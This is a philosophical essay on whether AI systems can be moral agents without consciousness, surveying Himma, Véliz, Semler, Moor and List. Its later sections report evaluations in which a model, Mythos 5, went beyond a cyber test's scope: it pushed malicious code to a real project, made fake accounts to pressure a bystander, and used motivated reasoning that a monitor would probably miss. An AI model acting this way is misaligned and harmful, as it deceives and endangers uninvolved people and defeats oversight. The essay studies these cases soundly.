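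Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. A being has phenomenal consciousness if there is something it is like to be that being, and a system has access consciousness if its memory and reasoning can use the information it holds. Sentience is a kind of phenomenal consciousness, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain. Semler accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, so the dispute is only about whether it has to feel anything.

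### Himma's argument from accountability

Kenneth Himma argues in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* that a moral agent does have to be conscious:

1. A moral agent is accountable for what it does.
2. Nothing is accountable unless it can freely choose its acts and knows right from wrong.
3. Both of these capacities presuppose consciousness.
4. Praise and blame also make sense only for a being that can feel such things as pride and shame.
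5. So nothing that lacks consciousness is a moral agent.

To choose freely, an agent must at least directly cause its own behaviour. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the man does not freely choose what he does next. To know right from wrong, an agent must have concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and grasp basic principles such as the one against harming people on purpose. It must also notice the facts that make a principle relevant, such as a loaded gun pointing at somebody's head, and apply the principle correctly in clear cases.

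The third step is doubtful for these abilities. A chatbot can explain which principle forbids shooting someone and why it applies. If the chatbot feels nothing, then either these abilities don't require consciousness or the chatbot only seems to have them. Himma could say that the chatbot doesn't understand the words it uses, but he would then need a separate argument that understanding requires consciousness.

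### Véliz's moral zombies

Carissa Véliz offers such an argument in *Moral zombies*. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, protect the weak, and threaten and betray people, just as humans do, but it would never feel guilt or sympathy. Véliz argues that it would not be a moral agent:

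1. A moral agent must govern itself and be accountable to others.
2. Both require it to respond to moral reasons as reasons, which means caring about them because it understands why they matter.
3. Only a being that has felt pleasure or pain can understand why causing them matters.
4. A moral zombie has never felt anything, so it is not a moral agent, however well it behaves.
5. Algorithms make some of the decisions that people used to make, such as whom to hire, but they feel nothing either. So they are not moral agents.

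Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps off. Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to the reason she gave, since it has no idea what hurting is like. A robot might offer to carry someone's heavy shopping, but the person's aching arms would be an instruction to the robot rather than a reason. Any "values" we gave such a machine would be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

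Véliz thinks nothing can identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately without some experience of pain, though people don't need to have felt every kind. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour by extrapolating from other pains. Because Véliz thinks this experience is necessary, she treats Moor's explicit and full ethical agents as a single category. If she is right, the language-model agent is only an implicit ethical agent, like a cash machine.

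Some of Véliz's examples concern machines' inability to question their goals rather than their inability to feel. A self-driving car cannot decide to enjoy the countryside instead of taking its owner to work, and a killer robot cannot become a pacifist. A moral zombie feels nothing, but it can question its goals, because by definition it does whatever people do, and some people become pacifists. So the two inabilities are different defects. Véliz connects them by arguing that feelings help people to change what their genes and culture have made them. For example, a person with a religious upbringing may change the course of their life because they feel dissatisfied. But other people leave a religion because an argument has convinced them.

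Véliz also wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. That is true of the hiring software and chess programs she discusses, but people now routinely change a language model's answer by arguing with it. Whether the model then responds to the argument as a reason is still in dispute.

### Moor's chess program

Moor asks why anyone would need consciousness to do ethics, since a computer can play chess without it. The program needs only enough information about the game and a way of processing it that usually leads to reasonable moves. He says the same about free will. People may need it to resist temptation, but engineers could build robots that have no temptations and are "more like angels than us". A robot without empathy could use a theory of human needs and watch for behaviour that reveals them.

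In 2007 Moor thought the most serious objection to ethical robots was their lack of common sense. Language models have a lot of common-sense knowledge, so that objection is much weaker now, but philosophers still disagree about consciousness.

The comparison with chess is incomplete because in ethics we also care why people do what they do. A chess move can win the game even if the player chose it by luck. But if two people each hand in a wallet, one because it belongs to somebody else and the other because there is a camera on the wall, only the first deserves moral credit. So the chess comparison supports the idea that an unconscious machine could make good ethical decisions, but not that it could deserve praise for them. Moor needs only the claim about decisions, because he thinks people should repair such machines rather than hold them morally responsible.

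### Semler's four capacities

Semler aims to show that an unconscious machine could also act for the right reasons. Suppose engineers ask philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent, but they can't make it conscious. Semler uses "moral agent" in the standard sense, unlike Floridi and Sanders, who dropped the usual mental conditions. The robot would need four capacities, and Semler argues that it could have each of them without feeling anything.

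A moral agent must first be capable of action, which means that its beliefs, desires and intentions cause what it does. Suppose Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard. Her desire, together with a belief about where the markers are, leads her to fetch one, and she doesn't have to feel anything to have that desire. Some philosophers think that desire involves pleasure. Semler replies that if getting what we want causes pleasure, the pleasure must be separate from the desire.

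Toddlers can act, but they are not moral agents because they lack moral concepts, such as wrongness. Having a concept means being able to use it accurately and flexibly. For example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. The concept of pain seems especially hard for an unconscious robot to acquire. The robot would not know how pain feels, but it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this knowledge is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

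The third capacity is responsiveness to moral reasons. Suppose Aleks can take a short path home, on which he would injure a bystander, or a longer one on which nobody gets hurt. To be responsive to moral reasons, he has to notice the bystander, treat the injury as a reason against the short path, and let that reason guide his choice. A reason guides his choice only if he would have chosen differently had the reasons been different, for example if the bystander had not been there.

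A person might do all of this by following a moral rulebook, so Semler adds moral understanding, using the philosopher Alison Hills's test. Suppose it was wrong to repeat Sam's secret because Sam told it in confidence. Someone who understands this can follow the explanation and put it in their own words. They can infer from the confidence that repeating the secret was wrong, and if told only that it was wrong, they can correctly explain why. They can also do both in a similar case, such as forwarding a private email.

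Like Semler, several philosophers mentioned in *Artificial Persons* (2026) argue that AI systems could have beliefs, desires or conceptual understanding without being conscious.

### Whether understanding needs some experience of pain

Véliz could reply that a person who has felt some pain can extrapolate to other pains, but a robot that has felt nothing has nothing to extrapolate from. Semler answers that extrapolation explains less than it seems to. Mel has been sad, but this doesn't enable her to understand depression, and a depressed friend might object if she claimed that it did. A person who has never been a refugee can understand why it matters morally that somebody is one. We cannot imagine what an octopus feels when it suffers, yet we understand why it is wrong to make it suffer.

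But all the people in these examples have felt something, as Semler acknowledges. Mel's sadness is not enough for her to understand depression, but it might still be necessary. Semler also accepts that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, which makes the argument partly speculative. The conclusion is therefore the modest one that anyone who requires consciousness has to explain why knowing all the other facts about pain, including that it is bad, would not be enough.

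One possible explanation is that people learn that pain is bad by feeling it, whereas a robot would have to take their word for it. This is awkward for Semler, because Hills herself distinguishes moral understanding from merely accepting what others say about right and wrong. The robot could explain that hitting people is wrong because it hurts them, but if asked why hurting is bad, it could only repeat what people had told it. Most people can't say much more than "because of how it feels" either. They do know how pain feels, which the robot does not, but it is unclear whether they need this knowledge to understand why hitting is wrong.

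Both sides of a related dispute about motivation draw on the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move us to act. Véliz concludes that moral agents need feelings. Semler points out that modern followers of Hume usually define a desire as a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. On that definition, an unconscious robot could want other people to be well off and act on that desire.

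The two disagree about whether a desire has to feel like anything. Thea's marker is a good example for Semler, but caring about a person seems different from wanting a marker, because it normally includes being upset when things go badly for them. Semler accepts that the robot would not care in that sense. That would make it a poor friend, but it might still be a moral agent, since we also give people credit for helping others out of duty without feeling any warmth towards them.

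### List's comparison with corporations

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, uses this case, which he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, to support holding companies themselves responsible. A company has no feelings of its own, yet many people think it can deserve blame. List extends the argument to AI:

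1. Something is fit to be held responsible if it can judge what is right and wrong and respond to those judgements, has the information it needs to make them, and controls what it does.
2. Some companies meet these conditions. They have ethics committees and other procedures for deciding what is permissible, and outsiders can challenge them with reasons and get reasons back.
3. Whether something meets the conditions does not depend on what it is made of.
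4. So an AI system could, in principle, be fit to be held responsible.

List does not claim that existing AI systems qualify. He also warns against calling something responsible just because there is nobody else to blame, because by that reasoning we could blame a hurricane.

The main objection is that companies consist of people, and people understand right and wrong. In reply, List cites formal results showing that a group's judgements can differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors agree that their company should fit an alarm to a ferry only if the danger is serious, the alarm would work, and the company can afford it.

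| | Is the danger serious? | Would the alarm work? | Can we afford it? | Should we fit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company's rule is to vote on each of the first three questions and follow the results, it will fit the alarm, even though every director thinks it shouldn't. The judgement that it should fit the alarm belongs to the company alone.

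This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a company's judgements are just those of its members. It is less helpful for AI, because each vote still came from a person who understood what a dangerous ferry is. List answers that if a company can give and respond to reasons, it doesn't matter how it does so. He admits that an AI system, with no human members, would need some other way of doing it. The comparison therefore counts against the idea that whatever we blame must itself have feelings, but it doesn't show that an agent could be responsible with no feelings anywhere in it.

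### Which capacities the four comparison cases have

| Capacity | Ordinary car | Car with driver assistance | Driverless taxi | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | No | No | In dispute | In dispute |
| Moral concepts | No | No | No | In dispute |
| Responsiveness to moral reasons | No | No | No, though it detects some morally relevant facts | In dispute |
| Moral understanding | No | No | No | In dispute |

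Semler (2025) applies the four capacities to real machines in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis that Véliz co-supervised. A robot vacuum cleaner avoids people only because they are obstacles. Autonomous vehicles treat people differently from other obstacles because their designers wanted to protect people in particular, but the vehicles cannot detect injustice or rights violations.

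Whether the taxi can act depends on what beliefs and desires are. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that something has beliefs and desires if assuming that it has them is a good way to predict its behaviour. A passenger might predict that the taxi will turn left because it "wants" to reach the station and "believes" that the main road is closed. Semler is unconvinced by similar claims about chess programs, because the way engineers trained a program explains its moves at least as well as beliefs and desires do.

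Semler concluded that the language models of 2023 and 2024 were not agents and had at most rudiments of the moral capacities. One reason was that they were unstable, in that a small change in a question's wording could produce a very different answer. In a game of twenty questions, a chatbot kept its answers consistent with one another without choosing an object at the start, and it named a different object each time the user regenerated its final answer.

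This is weaker evidence about today's language-model agents, which can often work on one task for hours and can keep notes. Suppose an agent is repairing a website. We can make a good guess about what it will do next if we treat it as wanting to find the fault and believing that the fault is in the database. We could not do so if we knew only that its developers trained it to predict words and complete tasks. On Dennett's view, there is therefore a reasonable case that the agent is capable of action. Philosophers who want evidence of the right internal states will need more than successful predictions.

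Semler has another objection that does not depend on how well the models perform. Developers train chatbots to give answers that human raters prefer, so a chatbot avoids sexist jokes only because the raters disliked them. Semler compares it to a man who doesn't tell a sexist joke because he knows the women in the room would stop talking to him. His conduct fits a moral reason, but he keeps quiet for a different one.

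The comparison is not quite fair, because the man is thinking about the women's reaction when he decides to keep quiet, whereas a chatbot's raters influenced it earlier, during training, much as parents influence children. Semler replies that children later become able to reflect critically on moral principles, and doubts that a system trained this way can. The important question is therefore what guides a model's conduct after training.

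For example, suppose a user asks a language-model agent to send a spreadsheet to a mailing list. The agent opens the file, finds that it contains patients' diagnoses, and asks whether the patients have agreed. By Semler's standard, this would be the conduct of a moral agent only if all of the following were true:

- The agent has fairly stable internal states that work as beliefs, desires and intentions, and these caused it to stop.
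- It can apply concepts such as harm and consent to unfamiliar cases, and was not just reacting to the word "diagnosis".
- It treated the patients' interests as a reason not to send the file, although nobody had mentioned ethics, and it would have sent the file if they had consented.
- It can explain why consent matters here and work out what follows for a different case, such as somebody's private photographs.

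An agent that met these conditions would be very unlike a car, even if it felt nothing. Experimenters can study some of the conditions by changing one detail at a time, for example by adding a note that all the patients have consented.

### Whether a machine could merely imitate understanding

Language models learn from a lot of human writing, including moral philosophy, so they might produce the right explanations without understanding them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns against inferring moral understanding from good answers, and adds that a single model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) recommends judging models by their outputs anyway, because nobody has direct access to their internal states, but describes their moral behaviour as a simulation.

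One worry is that a model might do well on familiar dilemmas for the wrong reasons, by repeating patterns from its training text. Unfamiliar cases can expose such imitation. This worry is also no objection to Semler, who requires the right causes as well as the right outputs. List similarly treats the fact that we can interpret something as an agent as evidence that it is one, not as what makes it one.

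The other worry is that a machine might have all the right internal workings and still feel nothing. No test of behaviour could reveal this, since a philosophical zombie would pass every one. But anyone who calls such a machine an imitation assumes that real understanding includes feeling, and Véliz and Semler disagree about that.

Describing how the model generates text, as Keshet does, doesn't settle either worry. Semler cites the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, who point out that a piano can produce harmony even though one can describe it as a collection of hammers striking strings.

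### Whether blame is pointless for something that cannot suffer

Véliz thinks that punishing a robot would be only for show, since locking it in a cell would not punish it unless it valued freedom. Like Johnson, she worries that we might overlook the people responsible.

Semler accepts that some of our practices would be out of place with an unconscious agent, such as praising it to make it happy, but it could still deserve the praise. Blame can be a judgement that someone did wrong without an excuse, a demand that they explain themselves and do better, or a punishment. Only punishment clearly requires something that can suffer or lose what it values. People still blame dead tyrants for their crimes, which shows that blame can be appropriate when punishment is impossible. The example doesn't prove that an unconscious being could be blameworthy, because the tyrants had feelings when they acted.

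In *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, the blogger timfduffy argues that holding language models responsible could be useful, because models that regard themselves as moral agents may act more consistently on their values. The post opposes using moral responsibility to justify rewarding or punishing them. If this is right, blame could be useful even for something that can't suffer. But Floridi's example of small children shows that blame can be useful without being deserved.

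A more practical difficulty is deciding what to blame. timfduffy leans towards blaming the particular instance of a model that made the choice, since instances can differ and share little or no memory. But that instance may have stopped running before anyone discovers the harm. Nobody can then ask it to apologise or do better, and a new instance may know nothing of what happened. A company usually still exists when the harm is discovered, and has records and money. List suggests that AI systems in high-stakes settings might need their own assets or insurance to pay compensation, or human representatives who take on full responsibility.

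Behdadi and Munthe propose asking how far to include machines in human practices of responsibility, instead of whether they are really moral agents. Véliz finds this unsatisfying because people have practical reasons for asking whether a machine is a moral agent. If it is not, someone else has to take responsibility for what it does.

### What greater intelligence would change

If Himma and Véliz are right, greater intelligence will not make a machine a moral agent unless the machine is also conscious. Véliz thinks machines might one day have values of their own, but only if they became sentient, which might require a body. She also cites psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent but lack guilt and sympathy, and does not consider them full moral agents. Semler replies that they may be bad moral agents, or may have trouble governing their own conduct. In either case, psychopaths are sentient,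 so they are better evidence that intelligence is not enough for moral agency than that sentience is necessary for it.

For Semler and List, intelligence matters only if it brings the capacities they require. Intelligence would probably help with moral understanding, since Hills's test largely tests reasoning, and it could help a machine notice morally relevant facts. It is less likely to make the machine act on those facts. A clever fraudster, for example, may understand why the victims would object and use that understanding to deceive them.

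A third possibility is that enough intelligence would make something a moral agent. Véliz considers an opponent who thinks the only thing keeping algorithms from being moral agents is that they are not yet clever enough, and that a "master algorithm" with general intelligence would be one. This opponent needs both the Kantian view of rationality that Müller describes and the further claim that a being that grasps morality will also be moved by it. The fraudster seems to be a counterexample, though a Kantian would answer that the fraudster reasons well about other people but badly about what to do.

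## What the behaviour of current AI systems shows

Moor suggested in 2007 that people could ask a robot to justify its decisions and compare those decisions with human judgements about what it should do. Language models have made both kinds of evidence easy to collect. By 2026 researchers also had detailed records of what AI agents did when they could harm somebody, and these actions did not always match what the same models said about right and wrong.

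### Moor's empirical test

Moor thought a robot might decide well in some situations and badly in others, so evidence of its competence would apply only to a particular area. He preferred to assess a robot's justifications rather than just compare its decisions with people's. Ethical standards are fuzzy and allow for disagreement, so a robot that disagrees with most people may still have a good reason.

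Moor also separated whether a robot is competent from whether people should use it. A robot might be competent to choose a woman's next meal, but she would probably want to choose for herself. But he thought the human relief effort after Hurricane Katrina was so incompetent that a robot might have distributed help more fairly.

According to *Black Box Deployed*, Mittelstädt and colleagues found in 2024 that three chatbots outperformed human participants on tests of judgement in social situations, and that the chatbots' suggestions agreed well with experts' ratings. A car could not take such a test, but the tests measure whether a chatbot can identify appropriate behaviour, which many people can do without behaving that way.

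Moor's preference for justifications has held up less well, because a language model is good enough at producing persuasive text to defend a decision it did not make or argue both sides of a dilemma. Its justifications are therefore good evidence only that it can use moral concepts in an argument. In 2007 it was reasonable to suppose that a machine able to defend a wide range of ethical decisions would also need some way of making them.

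### Ten criteria for language models

*Black Box Deployed* is a later version of Moor's approach for language models. Moor hoped that robots would one day act on ethical understanding, whereas the newer proposal asks only whether a system reliably approximates what a human moral agent would do. The proposal has ten criteria:

| Criterion | What the system should do | How researchers might measure it |
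|---|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Behave in ways that people could defend ethically | Ratings by people or expert panels |
| Context sensitivity | Respond to morally relevant details of a situation | The same ratings, across varied dilemmas |
| Normative integrity | Keep to a defined set of values and resist biases in its training data | Stress tests and audits of the data |
| Metaethical awareness | Acknowledge reasonable disagreement and the limits of its knowledge | Ambiguous moral questions |
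| Systemic resilience | Keep behaving well under attack or strain | Deliberate attempts to make it misbehave |
| Trustworthiness | Have a record that justifies relying on it | The other criteria, plus surveys of users |
| Corrigibility | Change when people correct or retrain it | Speed and success of corrections |
| Partial transparency | Give useful, if incomplete, insight into its decisions | Clarity and usefulness of its stated reasoning |
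| Functional autonomy | Carry out complex moral tasks without constant supervision | Tasks completed within ethical limits |
| Moral imagination | Find good responses to new dilemmas and criticise bad norms | Expert assessment of its solutions |

An ordinary car could do well on some of these. Surviving a crash test is roughly equivalent to resilience, and having its faults corrected at a garage is roughly equivalent to corrigibility. But a car has no equivalent of moral imagination. *Black Box Deployed* illustrates this quality with *Huckleberry Finn*, in which Huck helps Jim escape from slavery. A model trained on American texts from before the Civil War might condemn Huck, as most of their writers would have, but a model with moral imagination would see that he was right.

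The proposal also includes a defence of "sound confabulation". A model's explanation may not reflect how the model reached its decision, but it can still be a coherent and ethically respectable argument for that decision. People also often judge by intuition and find their reasons afterwards.

This defence is fair if the purpose is to check one decision. A hospital committee, for example, can approve a treatment because of an argument the doctor never considered. The defence is less helpful for deciding whether to trust the system next time, because an explanation unconnected with what caused one decision is a poor guide to the next.

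Sceptics may object that simulated ethics is "moral fakery", like an actor's portrayal of a virtuous character. *Black Box Deployed* replies that people who deploy an AI system need to know whether it behaves acceptably, not whether it is a moral agent. That is reasonable, and it fits the weak-agency claim, because a system could satisfy all ten criteria and still not be responsible for anything. The proposal suggests that culpability probably lies with designers, companies or regulators.

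### An attack on a bystander

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. One of them, Mythos 5, from the American company Anthropic, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes such tests as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off.

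Mythos 5 acted outside the simulated network used in the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting it. The project did not accept the code, and AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm had resulted.

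In its written reasoning, the model had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Such a mistake, if sincere and reasonable, would excuse a person. For example, an actor may shoot and kill somebody without deserving blame if he had every reason to believe the gun was a prop. So it matters whether the model had good grounds for its mistake, and whether it would have stopped if it had known the people were real.

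### Facts and orders

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied both questions for AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, an AI agent periodically replaces the full record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

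After about four additions, most of the model's answers described an attack as harmful and out of bounds, but its conduct did not change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every observed run. When the researchers also added a section explicitly prohibiting an attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12 per cent), though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

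Semler's test looks at what changes when the reasons change. On this test, Mythos 5's answers responded to the facts, but its conduct did not. The order had a much larger effect than the facts that made it appropriate, as one would expect from a system that follows instructions without being moved by the reasons behind them. However, the order came on top of all 16 additions, so the facts may have made it more effective.

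Mythos 5 could say that its attack would harm a real person, whereas a car with automatic emergency braking stops when it detects a pedestrian but cannot explain why hitting one is wrong. The brakes, however, are much more dependable than Mythos 5 was.

People who fail to act on their moral judgements are still moral agents. Many drivers agree that texting at the wheel is wrong but do it anyway, and we blame them more because they know better. If Mythos 5's conduct proved that it had no moral understanding, theirs would prove that they had none either.

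But the driver who texts is the same person who disapproves of texting. In the experiment, the model's answer and its attack came from separate continuations of one summary, and nobody had put the question to the run that attacked. The experiment shows a mismatch between how the model tends to answer and how it tends to act, rather than a single agent knowingly going against its own judgement. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training the model to behave well may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

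Some runs came closer to the human case. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 per cent of the attacking runs included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In a few of these, the model dropped a plan against one target after such reasoning but later attacked the maintainer. Dropping the plan looks from the outside like a response to a moral reason, although a model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour.

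The mismatch also depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in only three models. So a model may not have a single settled judgement about a case for researchers to compare with its conduct.

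### Arguments for carrying on

It is easier to judge whether Mythos 5 had good grounds for its mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument about the maintainer that they considered clearly invalid, and counted how often each model used them. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But human programmers use coding assistants too, so the file was no evidence either way.

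The invalid arguments that the researchers found all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model. It also became more likely to deny that the maintainer was real as the task went on, although the evidence did not support this. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning".

People reason this way as well. A driver late for work may decide that the road is empty enough to speed. In people the bias comes from wanting something, but the model's behaviour may have a simpler explanation. If training rewards finished tasks, it may strengthen whatever reasoning allows a task to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues favour this sort of explanation, but they lacked the information about Mythos 5's training needed to confirm it.

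On either explanation, the behaviour is unlike a fault in a car. A dirty sensor may cause a driverless taxi to miss a pedestrian, but the taxi does not construct an argument that the pedestrian is a dummy, or become more convinced of it as it nears its destination.

Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models, so greater intelligence did not bring better moral judgement here. A Kantian could again answer that this was a failure of reason, but a model can evidently become better at difficult technical work without becoming more careful about whom it may harm.

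This is a difficulty for Moor's preferred test, because the justifications can mislead an assessor who reads nothing else. Anthropic found the same bias in an earlier incident of its own involving Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring system would probably not have flagged that behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

### Why some models held back

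To test whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Each model had a cybersecurity task with a specified target, but could also attack people unconnected to the task. The researchers recorded how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to these bystanders and, when they did not, the main reasons they gave in their written reasoning.

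| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reasons for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harm or the limits of the task |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harm or the limits of the task |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harm or the limits of the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harm or the limits of the task |
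| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harm or the limits of the task |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never attempted a delivery, so they would look the same if judged only by their final decisions. But GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles such as the difficulty of the attack, while Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of its task. A model that holds back only because an attack is difficult may go ahead when it gets easier. The researchers treat these reasons as only indicative, since many runs contained a mixture of reasons and some were hard to interpret.

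The table shows no consistent relation between ability and conduct. Among OpenAI's models, the rate of attempts rose from 0 to 7 to 32 per cent as the models became more capable. Among Anthropic's, it rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and then fell sharply in later models. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt.

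The later Anthropic models raise the opposite doubt. They raised the possibility that they were being tested far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. They may have held back because they had become better at respecting bystanders, or because they had become better at recognising a test, like a person who hands in a wallet only because there is a camera. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell which. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on this point.

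### "A severe form of dishonesty"

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called Mythos 5's behaviour in the July incident "a severe form of dishonesty". People do not normally call a car dishonest, even one that misleads them. Volkswagen was found in 2015 to have sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. The cars gave misleading test results, but only people at Volkswagen were dishonest.

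Volkswagen's engineers had written the trick into the software, whereas no one had programmed Mythos 5 to set up fake accounts for this maintainer. The model arrived at that plan while pursuing a task, and the plan could work only by giving a person false beliefs. "Dishonest" therefore describes how the behaviour worked much better than "faulty" does.

The word does not settle whether the model meant to deceive anyone. Keshet would deny that it meant anything. On Dennett's approach, it is reasonable to say that the model intended the maintainer to believe the accounts were real, because someone who assumed this could have predicted what it did next. Both sides can agree on everything in the record of the run, so more records of the same kind are unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

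Calling a model dishonest does not make it responsible, just as calling a small child's fib a lie does not make the child responsible. People's decisions also mattered in the July incident. Anthropic had trained the model, and AISI's testers had switched on the internet access and turned off the safeguards. Bot Mutiny quotes AISI's acknowledgement that the testers' choices had enabled the behaviour to some degree.

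### Asking a model for judgement

Developers have begun to ask their models to use judgement, which no manufacturer asks of a car. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address, and that they must also remain faithful to human intent and oversight.

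The AISI scenarios illustrate why a developer would want this. The instructions named a target, but no set of instructions could list every person the model should leave alone. A driverless taxi also meets situations its engineers did not foresee, but they can prepare it for most of them by specifying what it should avoid hitting. People give language-model agents too wide a range of tasks for developers to prepare them in the same way.

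OpenAI organised the revised Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Setting these values for a model resembles the expectation that others place on a moral agent, which is the second feature in Brey's definition. Engineers apply an ordinary technical standard themselves, for example when they use a safety standard to decide how high to build a dike. But OpenAI wants the model itself to apply these principles, so it is asking for what Moor called an explicit ethical agent.

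Asking models for judgement does not show that they have it. OpenAI accepts that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec and is looking for training methods that would help, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on one by Reuters. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises the guidance itself. He complains that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they teach little about difficult cases. That is a serious weakness in a document meant to encourage judgement, because easy cases need the least of it. He also finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the revision does not suddenly change what OpenAI expects.

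OpenAI also wants models to use this judgement on other people's behalf. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation of the five values, and it means working out what users, developers and OpenAI want instead of following their words literally. That falls short of moral autonomy and is closer to what an employer asks of a trusted human assistant, who should use common sense but stay within the job. If the assistant's poor judgement hurts somebody, we can blame the assistant as well as the employer. A model does not become able to share the blame just because OpenAI asks it for the same good sense.

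## What experiments show about how people judge machines

Ordinary people may blame an AI system for harm whether or not it can share the blame. Psychologists study this by describing machines to people, often machines that have hurt somebody, and asking how much blame each party deserves. In most experiments, people give the machine some blame, and the amount depends on the details of the story. If they thought of AI as they think of a car, they would give it little or none.

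### Where people place AI

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 people in the United States about 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a plate, a river, a crab, a corporation and an adult human. Each participant judged 13 of the 26, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each. To measure moral agency, the researchers asked how morally wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person, and how much moral responsibility it would deserve for a bad outcome it caused. They averaged the two answers, each given on a scale from 0 to 100.

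A plate scored 9.33, a Roomba robot vacuum 23.20, a Tesla Full Self-Driving car 54.58 and an adult human 94.28. The Roomba's score was close to a crab's, ChatGPT's to a cat's and the Tesla's to a chimpanzee's. All 14 AI systems scored well below a corporation. These are averages, so the Tesla's score could mean that most people chose the middle of the scale, or that some chose very low numbers and others very high ones.

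Participants did not rate an ordinary car, so the study does not directly test whether people see AI and cars alike. The closest things they rated were a plate and a computer hard drive, and every AI system scored higher than both. But an ordinary car might also have scored higher than a plate, simply because a car can injure people.

The description of the Tesla mentioned "human supervision", so it matches the car with driver assistance among the four comparison cases. Participants rated it above AgentGPT, a language-model agent that breaks instructions into smaller tasks, even though the agent would rank at least as high as the car on Moor's scale. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people may have responded to how much harm each system could do. If so, the ratings partly reflect the size of a machine's effects rather than its grade of agency.

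### Intelligence and perceived moral agency

Cicero, an AI system that Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, scored higher for mental agency than any other AI, at 39.42. This score averaged two ratings, one for making plans and working towards goals and one for self-control. Participants had read that Cicero could negotiate, cooperate and deceive. Yet for moral agency it scored higher than only two other AI systems, the Roomba and AlphaZero, a program that beats the best human players at chess and Go. People can evidently think a machine is a good planner without thinking it is very blameworthy.

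Ladak and colleagues found that mental agency and moral agency were still related. An AI rated ten points higher for mental agency tended to be rated about three points higher for moral agency. Ratings of mental agency and of the capacity to feel together explained only 11 per cent of the variation in moral agency ratings, leaving most of it unexplained.

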